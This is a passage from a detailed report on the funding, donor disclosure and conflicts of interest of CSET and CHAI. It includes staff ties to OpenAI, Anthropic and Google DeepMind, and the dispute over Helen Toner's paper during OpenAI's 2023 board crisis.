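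Most of the gifts are too small to create dependence, however. Apple, Leidos, Forterra and Nvidia gave at most $315,000 between them in 2025, about 2 percent of what the founding funder had given in an average year. Nvidia's gift was less than $15,000, which wouldn't pay a research assistant for long. CSET could lose all four companies and hardly notice. (The bands are not perfectly reliable: Forterra's gift was at least $15,000 in the 2025 report, but CSET's running list puts its lifetime total below that.)

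Google's $2 million made up between about 13 and 58 percent of the gifts of 2025, depending mainly on how much Falls gave. Google is also one of the frontier labs whose models CSET writes about. CSET and Google DeepMind held a joint workshop on the risks of advanced AI in July 2023, before any Google entity appeared on a donor list. Companies have information that policy researchers need, so some contact would continue without gifts, but a gift gives CSET a reason to want to stay on good terms with the company.

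Commercial money has been a minor part of CSET's funding over its whole life. Even counting each company on the running list at the top of its donation band, the companies, Google.org and the Frontier Model Forum's fund together gave about $3.5 million, or around 3 percent of the founding funder's total. By amount, CSET seems to have moved from one large donor toward a mixture of savings, one wealthy individual and one technology company's charity, rather than toward dependence on several companies.

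### From general support to projects

The change in what donors are paying for may affect CSET's work more than the change in who they are. Almost all of the founding funder's money after the launch was general support. When Murdick praised freedom from short-term deliverables in 2021, it was this money that made the freedom possible. Much of what other donors have given comes with a topic attached:

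- Hewlett's $5 million went to the CyberAI program, although its 2024 grant was for the center as a whole.
- The Rockefeller Foundation paid for meetings and research on how the federal government could use generative AI to improve people's lives.
- The McGovern Foundation gave $500,000 for CyberAI, partly, as CSET announced, to develop a more diverse workforce and protect democratic ideals in cybersecurity.
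- Google.org's $2 million was for making scientific research data easier to use, with the help of large language models.

The Google.org award led to a prominent new initiative. CSET's *Project Atlas* describes the initiative's aims in nearly the same words as the award announcement, and Toner named the project as one of four research priorities for the coming year. Google did not necessarily choose the topic, since the project builds on the Map of Science, a tool CSET had already developed, and CSET may well have proposed it. Still, CSET had other projects it might have expanded, and a company's charity agreed to pay for this one.

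That kind of selection is milder than pressure on conclusions, and Project Atlas seems poorly suited to corporate influence anyway, since a database of scientific papers has little bearing on whether the government should license AI models or break up Google. The greater risk is that work on data attracts money while work on regulation does not, so the center slowly shifts toward data even if every report remains honest.

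Researchers now also take a larger part in fundraising. The duties in CSET's September 2026 job advertisement, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, include writing parts of proposals, reporting to funders and joining briefings for current and prospective funders. These are normal duties at a think tank, and a funder may learn more from the person doing the research than from a professional fundraiser. But a team leader who helps raise money for a project knows which proposals succeed, and has more need to know this than one at a center with a guaranteed budget.

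### CSET Forum

CSET has also created CSET Forum, a paid membership program for companies, foundations and individuals with a stake in security and technology research. It has three levels, Signature, Gold and Silver, with a separate Silver membership for individuals. CSET does not list the fees or members on its Forum page, although it offers members recognition on its website and in its annual report. Apple, Leidos, Forterra and Nvidia all first appeared as donors in the annual report that advertised the Forum, so some of their gifts may have been membership fees.

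Membership benefits include an annual luncheon, a quarterly newsletter and better seats for higher-paying members. Members can also attend roundtables with researchers and get early access to reports, blog posts and other products. Members at the top two levels can request private briefings, three for Signature and two for Gold. The program also offers private dinners with the executive director and other leaders.

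Early access to a report on a proposed export control could be worth money. A chip company that reads the report before Congress does can prepare its response, even if it cannot change the text, and an investor might trade on the information. How serious this is depends on details that the Forum page omits, such as how early members see a report and whether CSET has finished reviewing it by then. If the text is already final, members gain an advantage over the public but no influence over the findings.

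Private briefings are a more ordinary service. CSET gave more than 300 in 2023, and explaining research to people who might use it is a large part of its work. The Forum, however, charges for reliable access. A researcher who briefs the same company three times in a year will hear its objections each time, while a consumer group that hasn't paid the fee may get no meeting. The researcher may learn something useful from the company, but if paying members raise most of the objections, their concerns will seem more pressing than other people's, even if no one intends this.

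The Forum would have to raise much more money before CSET depended on it financially. If twenty companies each paid just under $100,000, the top of the 2025 band for Apple, Leidos and Forterra, the program would raise about $2 million a year, or 13 percent of what the founding funder used to give in an average year. However, CSET tells prospective members that the Forum will provide resources CSET needs to continue its work.

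CSET responds to worries about donors by repeating in its annual reports that its approach is "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives". Its funding policy does not cap gifts from companies or set rules for what Forum members may do with an early copy of a report. Such rules would make its independence easier to check.

Some evidence suggests that company money has not made CSET's staff timid. In 2025, the year of the Google.org gift, three of its analysts argued in *The Hill* that a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which many technology companies supported, would hold back American innovation and endanger national security. Analysts at a center intent on pleasing its commercial donors probably would not have written this, though one article cannot show what others at CSET chose not to write.

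### The founding funder's grants to CHAI

Open Philanthropy, CHAI's founding funder, increased its support over time. In 2019, it added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy renewed the launch grant with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, compared with $1.1 million a year under the launch grant. Open Philanthropy said the renewal was meant to help CHAI expand its research and train more students, so it was not an attempt to reduce the center's dependence on its main donor.

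More money reached CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides services to university research groups. An outside charity can often hire people and buy equipment faster than a public university. The grants to BERI for work with CHAI do not appear in a search for grants to Berkeley, but they belong in any calculation of how much CHAI depends on its founding funder.

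| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of CHAI, over five years |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff to assist CHAI |
| 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
| Probably January 2020 | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers for one year and other support for CHAI for two |
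| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| 2022 or later | BERI | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns, over two years |
| **Total** | | **$19,319,686** | |

About $1.6 million of the total, or 8 percent, passed through BERI. The first grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, let BERI hire people to help CHAI. The second, which Open Philanthropy recommended, paid for researchers BERI employed. The last supported interns, and Open Philanthropy first published its amount as $500,000.

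The true total is probably somewhat higher. The table leaves out any part of Open Philanthropy's January 2019 grant to BERI that was meant for CHAI. It also leaves out any share CHAI received of the $100,000 in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)*. BERI could spend that money on any of the several research groups it served, so outsiders can't tell how much went to CHAI.

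### CHAI's other income

By June 2022, CHAI had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave about 95 percent of the three funders' combined total. The EA Forum is an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

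The first figure appears to cover only grants made directly to Berkeley. Those now total $17.7 million, because Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024. If the entry was accurate in 2022, the revision added about $600,000, so the founding funder was still increasing its support more than seven years after CHAI opened.

The two smaller funders are legally independent of Moskovitz and Tuna, but they share many of Open Philanthropy's concerns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps donors choose among groups that work on humanity's long-term survival. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received that money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. BERI has been a channel for two different donors, so counting BERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy as three separate sources of money for CHAI would exaggerate its diversification.

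Effective Altruism Funds pools gifts from many people and lets small committees distribute them. One of these committees, the Long-Term Future Fund, granted CHAI $48,000 to hire research engineers (*May 2021*, 2021). That could pay part of one engineer's salary for a year, but it could not keep a center going. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in CHAI, a committee with similar views might well do so for the same reasons.

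The 95 percent figure leaves out Russell's grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Including the full $1.5 million, some of it for years after 2022, would lower the founding funder's share to 88 percent. If the National Science Foundation had also awarded Russell $10 million, the upper end of his 2016 request, the share would have fallen to about 58 percent. Large government awards are among the few realistic ways for a center like CHAI to stop depending on one philanthropist.

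Other research money that supports CHAI's professors and students is harder to count. A professor can use a federal grant to pay a student who belongs to CHAI, but the grant is usually in the professor's name, and the university may never record it as CHAI's. The professors' salaries come mainly from their universities. CHAI has ten faculty members at four universities, so these contributions could be large.

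CHAI's professors could continue much of their AI safety research without the founding funder, so that research is less dependent on the funder than the grant totals suggest. CHAI's shared activities are more dependent, because they rely on money given specifically for CHAI, and nearly all the identifiable money given for that purpose came from one donor.

Russell originally expected a fully developed CHAI to cost $7 million a year, and the 2021 grant would have covered 34 percent of that. CHAI may never have reached that size, in which case the grant covered a larger share. Without figures for CHAI's actual spending, the founding funder's share of its budget could be anything from a third to nearly all.

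The 2021 grant's five-year term ended around January 2026, and none of these records covers CHAI's income since then. Open Philanthropy renewed the launch grant about seven months before it ran out. On the same schedule, it would have decided on the next renewal around June 2025.

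## What the centers and their funder disclose

Open Philanthropy published a summary page for most of its grants until about the summer of 2025, and those pages are still among the best public sources on both centers. If it renewed CHAI's grant that summer, outsiders may never learn much about why.

### The funder's grants database

Open Philanthropy's page on CHAI's launch grant, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, is unusually informative. It includes Russell's budget estimates, a staff forecast that readers could check later, and a list of Russell's other research funding. Besides the Leverhulme grant, he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The page for the 2021 renewal covers a grant more than twice as large in a few sentences,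 with no forecast or reservations. Open Philanthropy noted there that it had updated the amount in April 2024, but gave neither the old figure nor the reason.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted each page, and the grant investigator, the staff member who had examined the grant, approved it. The investigator could then send the draft to the grantee, who might suggest corrections. Some awkward material remained after this review, such as the worries about premature regulation on the 2019 CSET page. That page also mentions Toner's earlier job at Open Philanthropy, but only in a short biography, and it does not address whether the connection affected the decision.

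The database has never been complete. Open Philanthropy left out some grants to protect people's safety or privacy, and others because publicity could help a grantee's political opponents prepare. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it still publishes the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months, with similar exceptions in rare cases. The political exception is reasonable for a campaign group in a hostile country, but more troubling in AI policy, where outsiders most want to know about the contentious grants. Nothing suggests that the funder has used the political exception for CSET or CHAI, but a missing entry is only moderate evidence that no grant exists.

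Tax records are a partial check on what the funder discloses. American private foundations must list their grants in public annual tax returns, so Good Ventures cannot omit a grant just because it is sensitive. But the returns can appear more than a year after a payment, and they don't cover grants from donor-advised funds. They also don't explain why the foundation chose to make a grant, only its amount and purpose.

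### How the bands changed

CSET names its donors and updates the list every year, but the list has become less precise about amounts. In its 2023 annual report, CSET placed Open Philanthropy alone in a band labeled "$100,000,000+". A year later, CSET again placed it alone in the top band, which was now labeled "$10,000,000+". Both lists covered all gifts since 2019, so Open Philanthropy's total could not have fallen.

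A reader with only the 2024 list can calculate the smallest share of CSET's money that Open Philanthropy could have given by counting Open Philanthropy at the bottom of its band, $10 million, and the other 19 donors at the top of theirs.

| Band in the 2024 report | Donors other than the founding funder | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000–$9,999,999 | 4 | $39,999,996 |
| $500,000–$999,999 | 1 | $999,999 |
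| $200,000–$499,999 | 5 | $2,499,995 |
| $15,000–$199,999 | 7 | $1,399,993 |
| $2,500–$14,999 | 2 | $29,998 |
| **All** | **19** | **$44,929,981** |

A reader of the 2024 report can conclude only that one donor provided at least 10 / (10 + 44.93), or about 18 percent, of CSET's money. The same calculation with the 2023 list gives a minimum of 100 / (100 + 22.41), or about 82 percent.

With Open Philanthropy counted at its known $105.25 million, its share on the 2024 list was between 70 and 95 percent, so 18 percent is not a realistic estimate. Most of the drop in the minimum from 82 to 18 percent comes from the new label. CSET had also gained donors and raised the ceiling of the second band from $6 million to just under $10 million, but with the old label those changes would have lowered the minimum only to 69 percent. On the running list in September 2026, with six donors in the second band,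 the minimum is 13 percent.

CSET may have changed the bands only to close a gap. The 2023 bands left out amounts between $6 million and $100 million, so a donor who had given $20 million would not have fit in any of them. The new bands close that gap, but CSET could also have closed it by adding a band from $10 million to $99,999,999 and keeping the old one above it.

CSET also shortened the text around the list. In 2023 it explained that Open Philanthropy had provided its seed funding and a second significant grant in 2021. The donor page of the 2024 report only thanks organizations and individuals in general terms. The facts were still public, since CSET had announced in 2021 that its main funder had brought its total funding to more than $100 million, and Open Philanthropy published the grants. Finding them takes a few minutes, but a congressional aide who opens one annual report probably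 won't search for them.

### Cumulative and annual lists

The 2025 report counts only that year's gifts. A cumulative list shows who built CSET, while an annual list shows who has recently chosen to support it. Either can mislead when used alone, since the cumulative list did not show the Hewlett Foundation's cutback and the 2025 list does not include the founding funder.

Reading the lists together helps, but they do not match perfectly. CSET thanked Eric Schmidt for a gift of at least $100,000 in 2025, but his name is not on the running list. CSET may have counted the gift under Schmidt Sciences, whose band is just wide enough to include it.

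Neither kind of list shows how much CSET spends. Most American think tanks are separate charities and must publish their total revenue in a tax return, though not their donors' names. CSET is part of Georgetown, so its income is reported only as part of the university's. If CSET published its annual spending and the percentage from its largest donor, readers would learn more about its funding dependence than they can from all its donor lists.

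### Conflict-of-interest rules at CSET

CSET's policy on staff interests requires employees to tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and material interests that may overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register and reviews them "biannually" and at the start of new projects. If there is a problem, the employee's project lead and the director of people and operations choose a remedy, such as recusal or an added disclosure in a report.

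Outsiders have to trust that this happens, because the register is internal and CSET's annual reports don't count recusals. The policy also doesn't specify who decides if the interests belong to the executive director. Disclosure in the report is only one possible remedy, so when a report contains none, the authors may have had no conflict, or their managers may have dealt with one in another way.

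CSET's staff must also follow Georgetown University's more precise *Financial Conflicts of Interest Policy*. Researchers on externally funded projects, who appear to include most CSET analysts, must report related financial interests every year and new ones within 30 days. The threshold is $5,000 in combined pay and shares for a publicly traded company, but any shares in a private company count. A university officer can then require an independent reviewer, public disclosure or the sale of the shares.

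The forms are "strictly confidential", and the rule on publications does little to inform readers. A researcher with a significant interest in a company must tell the publisher before publishing research that the company sponsored or that concerns its technology. This works well when the publisher is an outside journal, but when CSET publishes its own report, the researcher can satisfy the rule by telling CSET.

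Two of the rules on outside board seats exempt nonprofits. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a nonprofit board has controlled OpenAI. However, Georgetown University's *Financial Conflict of Interest* page lists serving as a director or trustee of an outside entity among the interests researchers should report, so the university may still learn of such a seat.

A larger gap is that neither CSET's policy nor Georgetown's covers dependence on the founding funder. Georgetown's rules are about personal gain from outside interests, and they exclude salaries that the university pays. An analyst whose whole Georgetown salary comes from one donor's grant therefore has no reportable conflict with that donor. The exclusion is sensible for a personnel policy, since otherwise almost every grant-funded researcher would have a conflict.

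### What CHAI and Berkeley make public

CHAI is vaguer about its donors. In the introduction to its 2023 progress report, Russell and the staff wrote that CHAI was supported by "independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective". They did not name the donors there, although Open Philanthropy was then two years into a grant of almost $12 million. They did name the National Science Foundation, which funded an October 2022 workshop, the first CHAI had held with government money.

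An academic laboratory can usually do this without consequence, because readers judge its papers by the proofs and experiments. But CHAI also advises governments. In the first five months of 2023, Russell met staff of three US senators, attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street and spoke repeatedly with negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. Officials at such meetings have as much reason to ask about CHAI's funding as about CSET's.

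CHAI is at Berkeley, a public university, so the California Public Records Act lets anyone request its grant agreements and correspondence, subject to exemptions. State rules also require professors who lead research to report their financial interests in many private sponsors on public forms. Georgetown, which houses CSET, is private and has no comparable duty. CSET publishes more voluntarily, but an outsider willing to request records could learn more about CHAI, including the terms of its grants.

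Individual papers are a third source. Since 2020, NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where CHAI students publish, has required authors to disclose outside funding and competing interests in accepted papers. These statements help readers check a particular result, but they can't be added up to get CHAI's budget, because a student might thank a federal fellowship without mentioning the donor who pays for the center's staff and events.

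### Testimony to Congress

Researchers who testify before the House of Representatives must complete a disclosure form. Brookings (2026), which publishes a list of contributors to comply with the rule behind the form, quotes the rule as covering "Federal grants or contracts" and payments from foreign governments. Witnesses also state on the form whether they hold posts such as director or adviser at an organization with an interest in the subject. The form does not cover private foundations. A CSET witness might have to report the National Science Foundation's gift of less than $200,000, if it related to the hearing, but not the $105 million from the founding funder.

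The Senate does not require even that much, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 study of think tank funding. CSET's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 highlight five appearances as witnesses. Toner, Bresnick and William Hannas each testified before a Senate committee, and two other analysts testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The House rule applied to only one of the five appearances, Toner's 2025 testimony on trade secrets before a House committee.

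The Quincy Institute found that many House witnesses ignored the form even when the rule applied to them. It also found that 34 percent of think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 came from organizations that disclosed no donors. When a witness comes from CSET, a committee can look up the center's donors.

### Think tank ratings

Outside ratings can be used to compare CSET with other think tanks, but the two best-known ones give it little coverage. Transparify, which awarded think tanks up to five stars for financial openness, last updated its ratings in 2018, the year before CSET opened. The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker began with 50 think tanks and now covers 75. Its *About* page names only some of them, more than 40, including university centers such as Harvard's Belfer Center but not CSET.

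The tracker's test is simple enough to apply to CSET anyway. Each yes-or-no question is worth one star, except that disclosing exact funding amounts earns two stars and makes the question about funding bands unnecessary.

| Question | Running list, September 2026 | List of 2025 gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public donor list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | No | Yes |
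| Does the think tank update its donor list every year? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give exact amounts? | No | No |
| If not, does it use four or more bands? | Yes | Yes |
| **Stars** | **3** | **4** |

Three stars would put CSET among the "partially transparent" think tanks, and four would put it in roughly the most transparent fifth. Oddly, the list that leaves out CSET's largest donor gets the higher score. Transparify's similar standard for four stars required at least four "precise" bands for donors above $5,000 and capped anonymous gifts at 15 percent. CSET's running list might meet that standard if a rater considered an open-ended band that contains most of the money to be precise.

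Neither scheme penalizes dependence on one donor. The Quincy Institute praised the Berggruen Institute, which has a single donor, for its openness. The praise is fair because openness and independence are different qualities. But the tests also miss changes that matter a great deal for judging dependence. For example, CSET would not have lost a star on the tracker's test by moving from "$100,000,000+" to "$10,000,000+".

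The tracker would also miss most of CSET's money. It records only funds from governments and large Pentagon contractors, and it counts each gift at the bottom of its band. It would show $15,000 from the National Science Foundation, probably another $15,000 from Leidos, and nothing from CSET's founding funder. The choice of funders reflects the interests of the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a less militarized foreign policy and built the tracker partly for that purpose.

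Still, CSET is more open than many of its peers. About 40 percent of the tracker's 75 think tanks disclose no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, a press release about the 2026 update. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia. The survey reached 335 think tanks in over 100 countries, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent*, so the sample from any one region may be small. The tracker may show a higher disclosure rate because it focuses on prominent think tanks.

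### Reasons for disclosing less

Think tanks that withhold donors' names usually cite donor privacy. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities told the Quincy Institute that it honors any donor's request for confidentiality unless the law forbids it. Brookings allows anonymity for some foundations and individuals but not for companies or governments, and nine anonymous donors gave it just under $4 million in 2023. Little of CSET's funding is anonymous. The two anonymous donors on its running list gave at most $215,000 combined, about 0.2 percent of what its founding funder gave.

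The information CSET withholds is mostly gift amounts. Open Philanthropy, Hewlett and Rockefeller have already published theirs, so privacy is a poor reason for CSET to withhold the exact figures. Individuals have a better claim to privacy, but it weakens as the gift grows. Few readers need to know whether someone gave $3,000 or $12,000, but because CSET reports only a range for Craig Falls, they can't tell whether he gave most of the money it raised in 2025. Exact disclosure is also practical, since the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank with dozens of funders, lists exact amounts in almost all cases.

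CSET Forum raises a related problem, because a donor list doesn't show what a donor received in return. The Wilson Center advertised private discussions and other benefits for $100,000 a year, but CSET does not publish its prices.

Staff privacy is a stronger argument for confidentiality. Georgetown's forms cover the finances of spouses and dependent children, who did not choose to work in public policy. Employees may also report doubtful cases more freely to a manager than in a public register. But readers usually need only the name of the company and the kind of tie, such as shares, paid advice or a board seat, not the value of anyone's holdings. Georgetown already allows its conflict officers to order public disclosure, so keeping the forms confidential doesn't rule out public statements.

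CSET could put a short statement of interests in every report, even when the authors have nothing to declare, as many medical journals do. Without one, readers must piece together an analyst's ties to an AI company from biographies, news reports and the companies' own announcements. The statement would need limits, perhaps to financial interests and outside positions from the past three years, because in such a small field a complete list of former employers and personal connections would be long and might make the important ties hard to find.

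## Center staff with roles at AI companies

The importance of a researcher's tie to an AI company depends on when they held the role and what they received for it.

Someone who works for a center and a company at once owes duties to both. They may learn things in one job that they can't use in the other, and they have reason to avoid embarrassing either employer. Someone who leaves a center for a company no longer writes the center's reports, so any bias would have come earlier, if the hope of a job made them gentler toward a likely employer. That bias would be hard to detect because few people announce where they want to work next.

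A salary gives someone a reason to keep a job, while shares give them a reason to want the company's value to rise, even after they leave. An unpaid board seat without shares creates neither motive, but it can still affect judgment because people tend to think well of an institution they help run. A director also has legal duties to the organization, even if the role is unpaid.

| Person | Role at the center | Role at a company | At the same time? | Pay and shares |
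|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | CSET, director of strategy | OpenAI, nonprofit board, 2021–2023 | Yes | Neither |
| Jack Clark | CSET, non-resident fellow | OpenAI, policy director | Yes | Salary; shares not public |
| Joel Meyer | CSET, advisory board | Anthropic, head of work with federal civilian agencies | Yes | Salary; shares not public |
| Anca Dragan | CHAI, faculty | Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment from 2024 | Yes | Salary; shares not public |
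| Pieter Abbeel | CHAI, faculty | OpenAI, Covariant, Amazon | Yes | Salary; founder's shares in Covariant |
| Jason Matheny | CSET, director until 2021 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustee in 2023 | No | No shares |
| Husanjot Chahal | CSET, research analyst | OpenAI, by 2023 | No | Salary; shares not public |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET, senior fellow | Anthropic, national security policy from 2025 | No | Salary; shares not public |

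### Toner's seat on OpenAI's board

Toner served on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, from September 2021 to November 2023, and was CSET's director of strategy throughout. In its announcement of her appointment, OpenAI (2021) presented the CSET job as a qualification, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised her understanding of AI around the world and her emphasis on safety. Toner took over the seat from Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

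Toner's board seat was unpaid, and OpenAI said publicly that its independent directors held no shares in the company, so she had no obvious financial reason to favor it. But she said in the announcement that OpenAI had produced some of the research and products that most excited her. A critic in 2021 would probably have worried that CSET would be too kind to OpenAI.

### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. It asks how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI. The answer it explores is the "costly signal", a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if they back down. CSET's summary of the paper describes four kinds:

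- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a country agrees to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret is one example.

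Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments, one on military AI and the other on AI and democratic values. The third compares OpenAI and Anthropic.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner credited OpenAI for publishing a "system card" on the risks of GPT-4 alongside the model, and noted that researchers had received it well. But they thought it had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That release, they wrote, created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through review faster. They compared the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of data labelers, and users' ability to get around its safety restrictions.

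The three authors judged Anthropic more favorably because it had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. They classed the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost, and wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. But Anthropic was then a small company with few customers, so it may have had less to lose by waiting.

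CSET's summary does not mention Toner's seat on OpenAI's board, but the full paper appears to disclose it in a footnote as an unpaid position. OpenAI had also announced the seat, and some of Toner's biographies listed it. Readers would mainly take such a footnote as a warning that an author might favor OpenAI, but the later complaint was that the paper was unfavorable to OpenAI. They also would not have learned from the footnote that CSET's founding funder had a stake in Anthropic.

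### Altman's objection and the board crisis

Altman met Toner to complain about the paper a few weeks before the board fired him. In an email seen by Metz, Mickle and Isaac of *The New York Times*, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He called the paper dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies that build AI.

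Senior OpenAI leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, then discussed whether to remove Toner from the board. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the events, reported that Altman tried to persuade other directors one at a time to remove her. When some of them compared notes, they concluded that he had given one director the misleading impression that another wanted Toner removed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarizes a similar account from *The New Yorker*, also from an unnamed source.

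OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was chief executive again and Toner was off the board.

The evidence suggests that Toner's CSET paper played only a limited role in Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Toner saying that Altman lied to other directors to push her out after the paper appeared, but also that the board was by then "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. Toner has an interest in this account because it shifts attention from her paper to Altman's conduct. But Sutskever, who regretted the firing within days, later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In 2024, the law firm WilmerHale,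 which investigated for OpenAI's new board, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors.

In a video deposition played at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner again described a wider pattern of secrecy and dishonesty, the Daily Journal reported. The most likely explanation is that the paper led to a dispute over Toner's seat, and that Altman's handling of it strengthened doubts several directors already had.

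The crisis also raised a question about Toner's attitude to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI. He recalled Toner as the most supportive director, but did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly. His account is one participant's memory two years later, and even if it is accurate, Toner could have supported a merger because OpenAI seemed about to collapse rather than out of attachment to Anthropic.

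### Two duties in conflict

CSET's readers needed Toner to write about OpenAI as she would about any other company. If she had softened the comparison with Anthropic to protect OpenAI, the paper would have been worse, and readers probably would never have known. As a director, though, she had a duty of loyalty to OpenAI, and a director who thinks the company has handled a product badly can normally say so in a board meeting. Altman's complaint would be strong at almost any ordinary company.

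OpenAI had told the public that its directors' duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", so helping officials judge AI companies' promises could be part of a director's job, even if it hurt OpenAI's reputation. Altman still had a point about the Federal Trade Commission, since a regulator might give a director's criticism extra weight even when it relies on public facts. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was a strange thing for a director to do and close to "obviously inappropriate". His opinion deserves attention because he voted to fire Altman and had no evident reason to side with him about the paper.

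Toner could have left the company case study to Imbrie and Daniels. That would have removed most of Altman's grievance, but CSET would still have had a conflict, because two of its researchers would have been judging a company that their center's strategy director helped govern. Leaving out OpenAI altogether would have been worse, because it was the most prominent AI company in the world, and a policy center loses something important if it can't write about such a company for fear of upsetting a colleague's board. Toner could have ended the conflict completely only by resigning from either CSET or OpenAI's board.

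Toner's board seat also exposed her to legal threats. She told The Wall Street Journal that during the revolt over Altman's firing, a lawyer for OpenAI claimed the directors would breach their duties if they did not resign and the company fell apart. Toner replied at the time that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Some scholars would respond less boldly, and one who expected such a warning might write more cautiously from the start.

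CSET became part of the dispute. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, used Toner's CSET title to mock her understanding of business. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the paper was mainly about governments and that he knew nothing of what had happened inside OpenAI. In the same interview he said that people who wanted to maximize profit from AI now had an advantage, and that this was concerning. Because Murdick was commenting on a fight that a senior member of his staff had just lost, readers could reasonably wonder how detached CSET's next paper on OpenAI would be, even if his conclusion, which many people shared, was right.

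### Matheny and Anthropic's trust

Jason Matheny, another CSET leader, took a role in governing Anthropic only after he had left the center. He left CSET for the White House in March 2021 and became president of RAND, a much larger research organization, in July 2022. Anthropic named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust holds special shares that let it choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not have a financial stake in the company.

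Matheny stepped down in December 2023, after only a few months as a trustee. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Nothing suggests that the position affected anything CSET published. Like Toner, he had held an independent role without shares at a frontier lab while helping to lead a research organization that advised the government on AI. Matheny gave up his company role before any public dispute over it, while Toner kept hers until the crisis forced her to leave.

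### CHAI's professors and graduates

Several of CHAI's professors have held paid jobs at companies, so their financial ties are stronger than Toner's. In early 2024 Anca Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while remaining on Berkeley's faculty. She had earlier worked for Waymo, a self-driving car company that shares a parent company with Google. Satinder Singh, one of CHAI's original professors at Michigan, has also worked at Google DeepMind.

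Pieter Abbeel has had the longest series of company roles. He worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, around the time CHAI opened, and then co-founded Covariant, which makes AI software for warehouse robots. Amazon hired him and the other founders in 2024 and licensed Covariant's technology. In December 2025, Amazon put him in charge of its frontier model research. He has also been an investment partner at a venture fund for AI start-ups, so his financial interests probably extend well beyond one employer.

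These ties seem unlikely to change the results of CHAI's technical work, because other researchers can check a proof or repeat an experiment. The ties could more easily influence which problems the professors find interesting. A professor who spends much of the week on a company's models will notice the problems those models have, and may lose interest in whether anyone should build them. Students have another reason to be careful if their supervisor is also a senior manager at a company where they hope to work.

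Many CHAI graduates go to frontier labs. Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went to Google DeepMind, and Micah Carroll joined OpenAI. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Adam Gleave co-founded the nonprofit FAR.AI. Graduates who want to make advanced AI safer also have a good reason to join a lab, because the labs have the most capable models. Their moves are therefore weak evidence of whether the hope of a job influenced anyone's research at CHAI.

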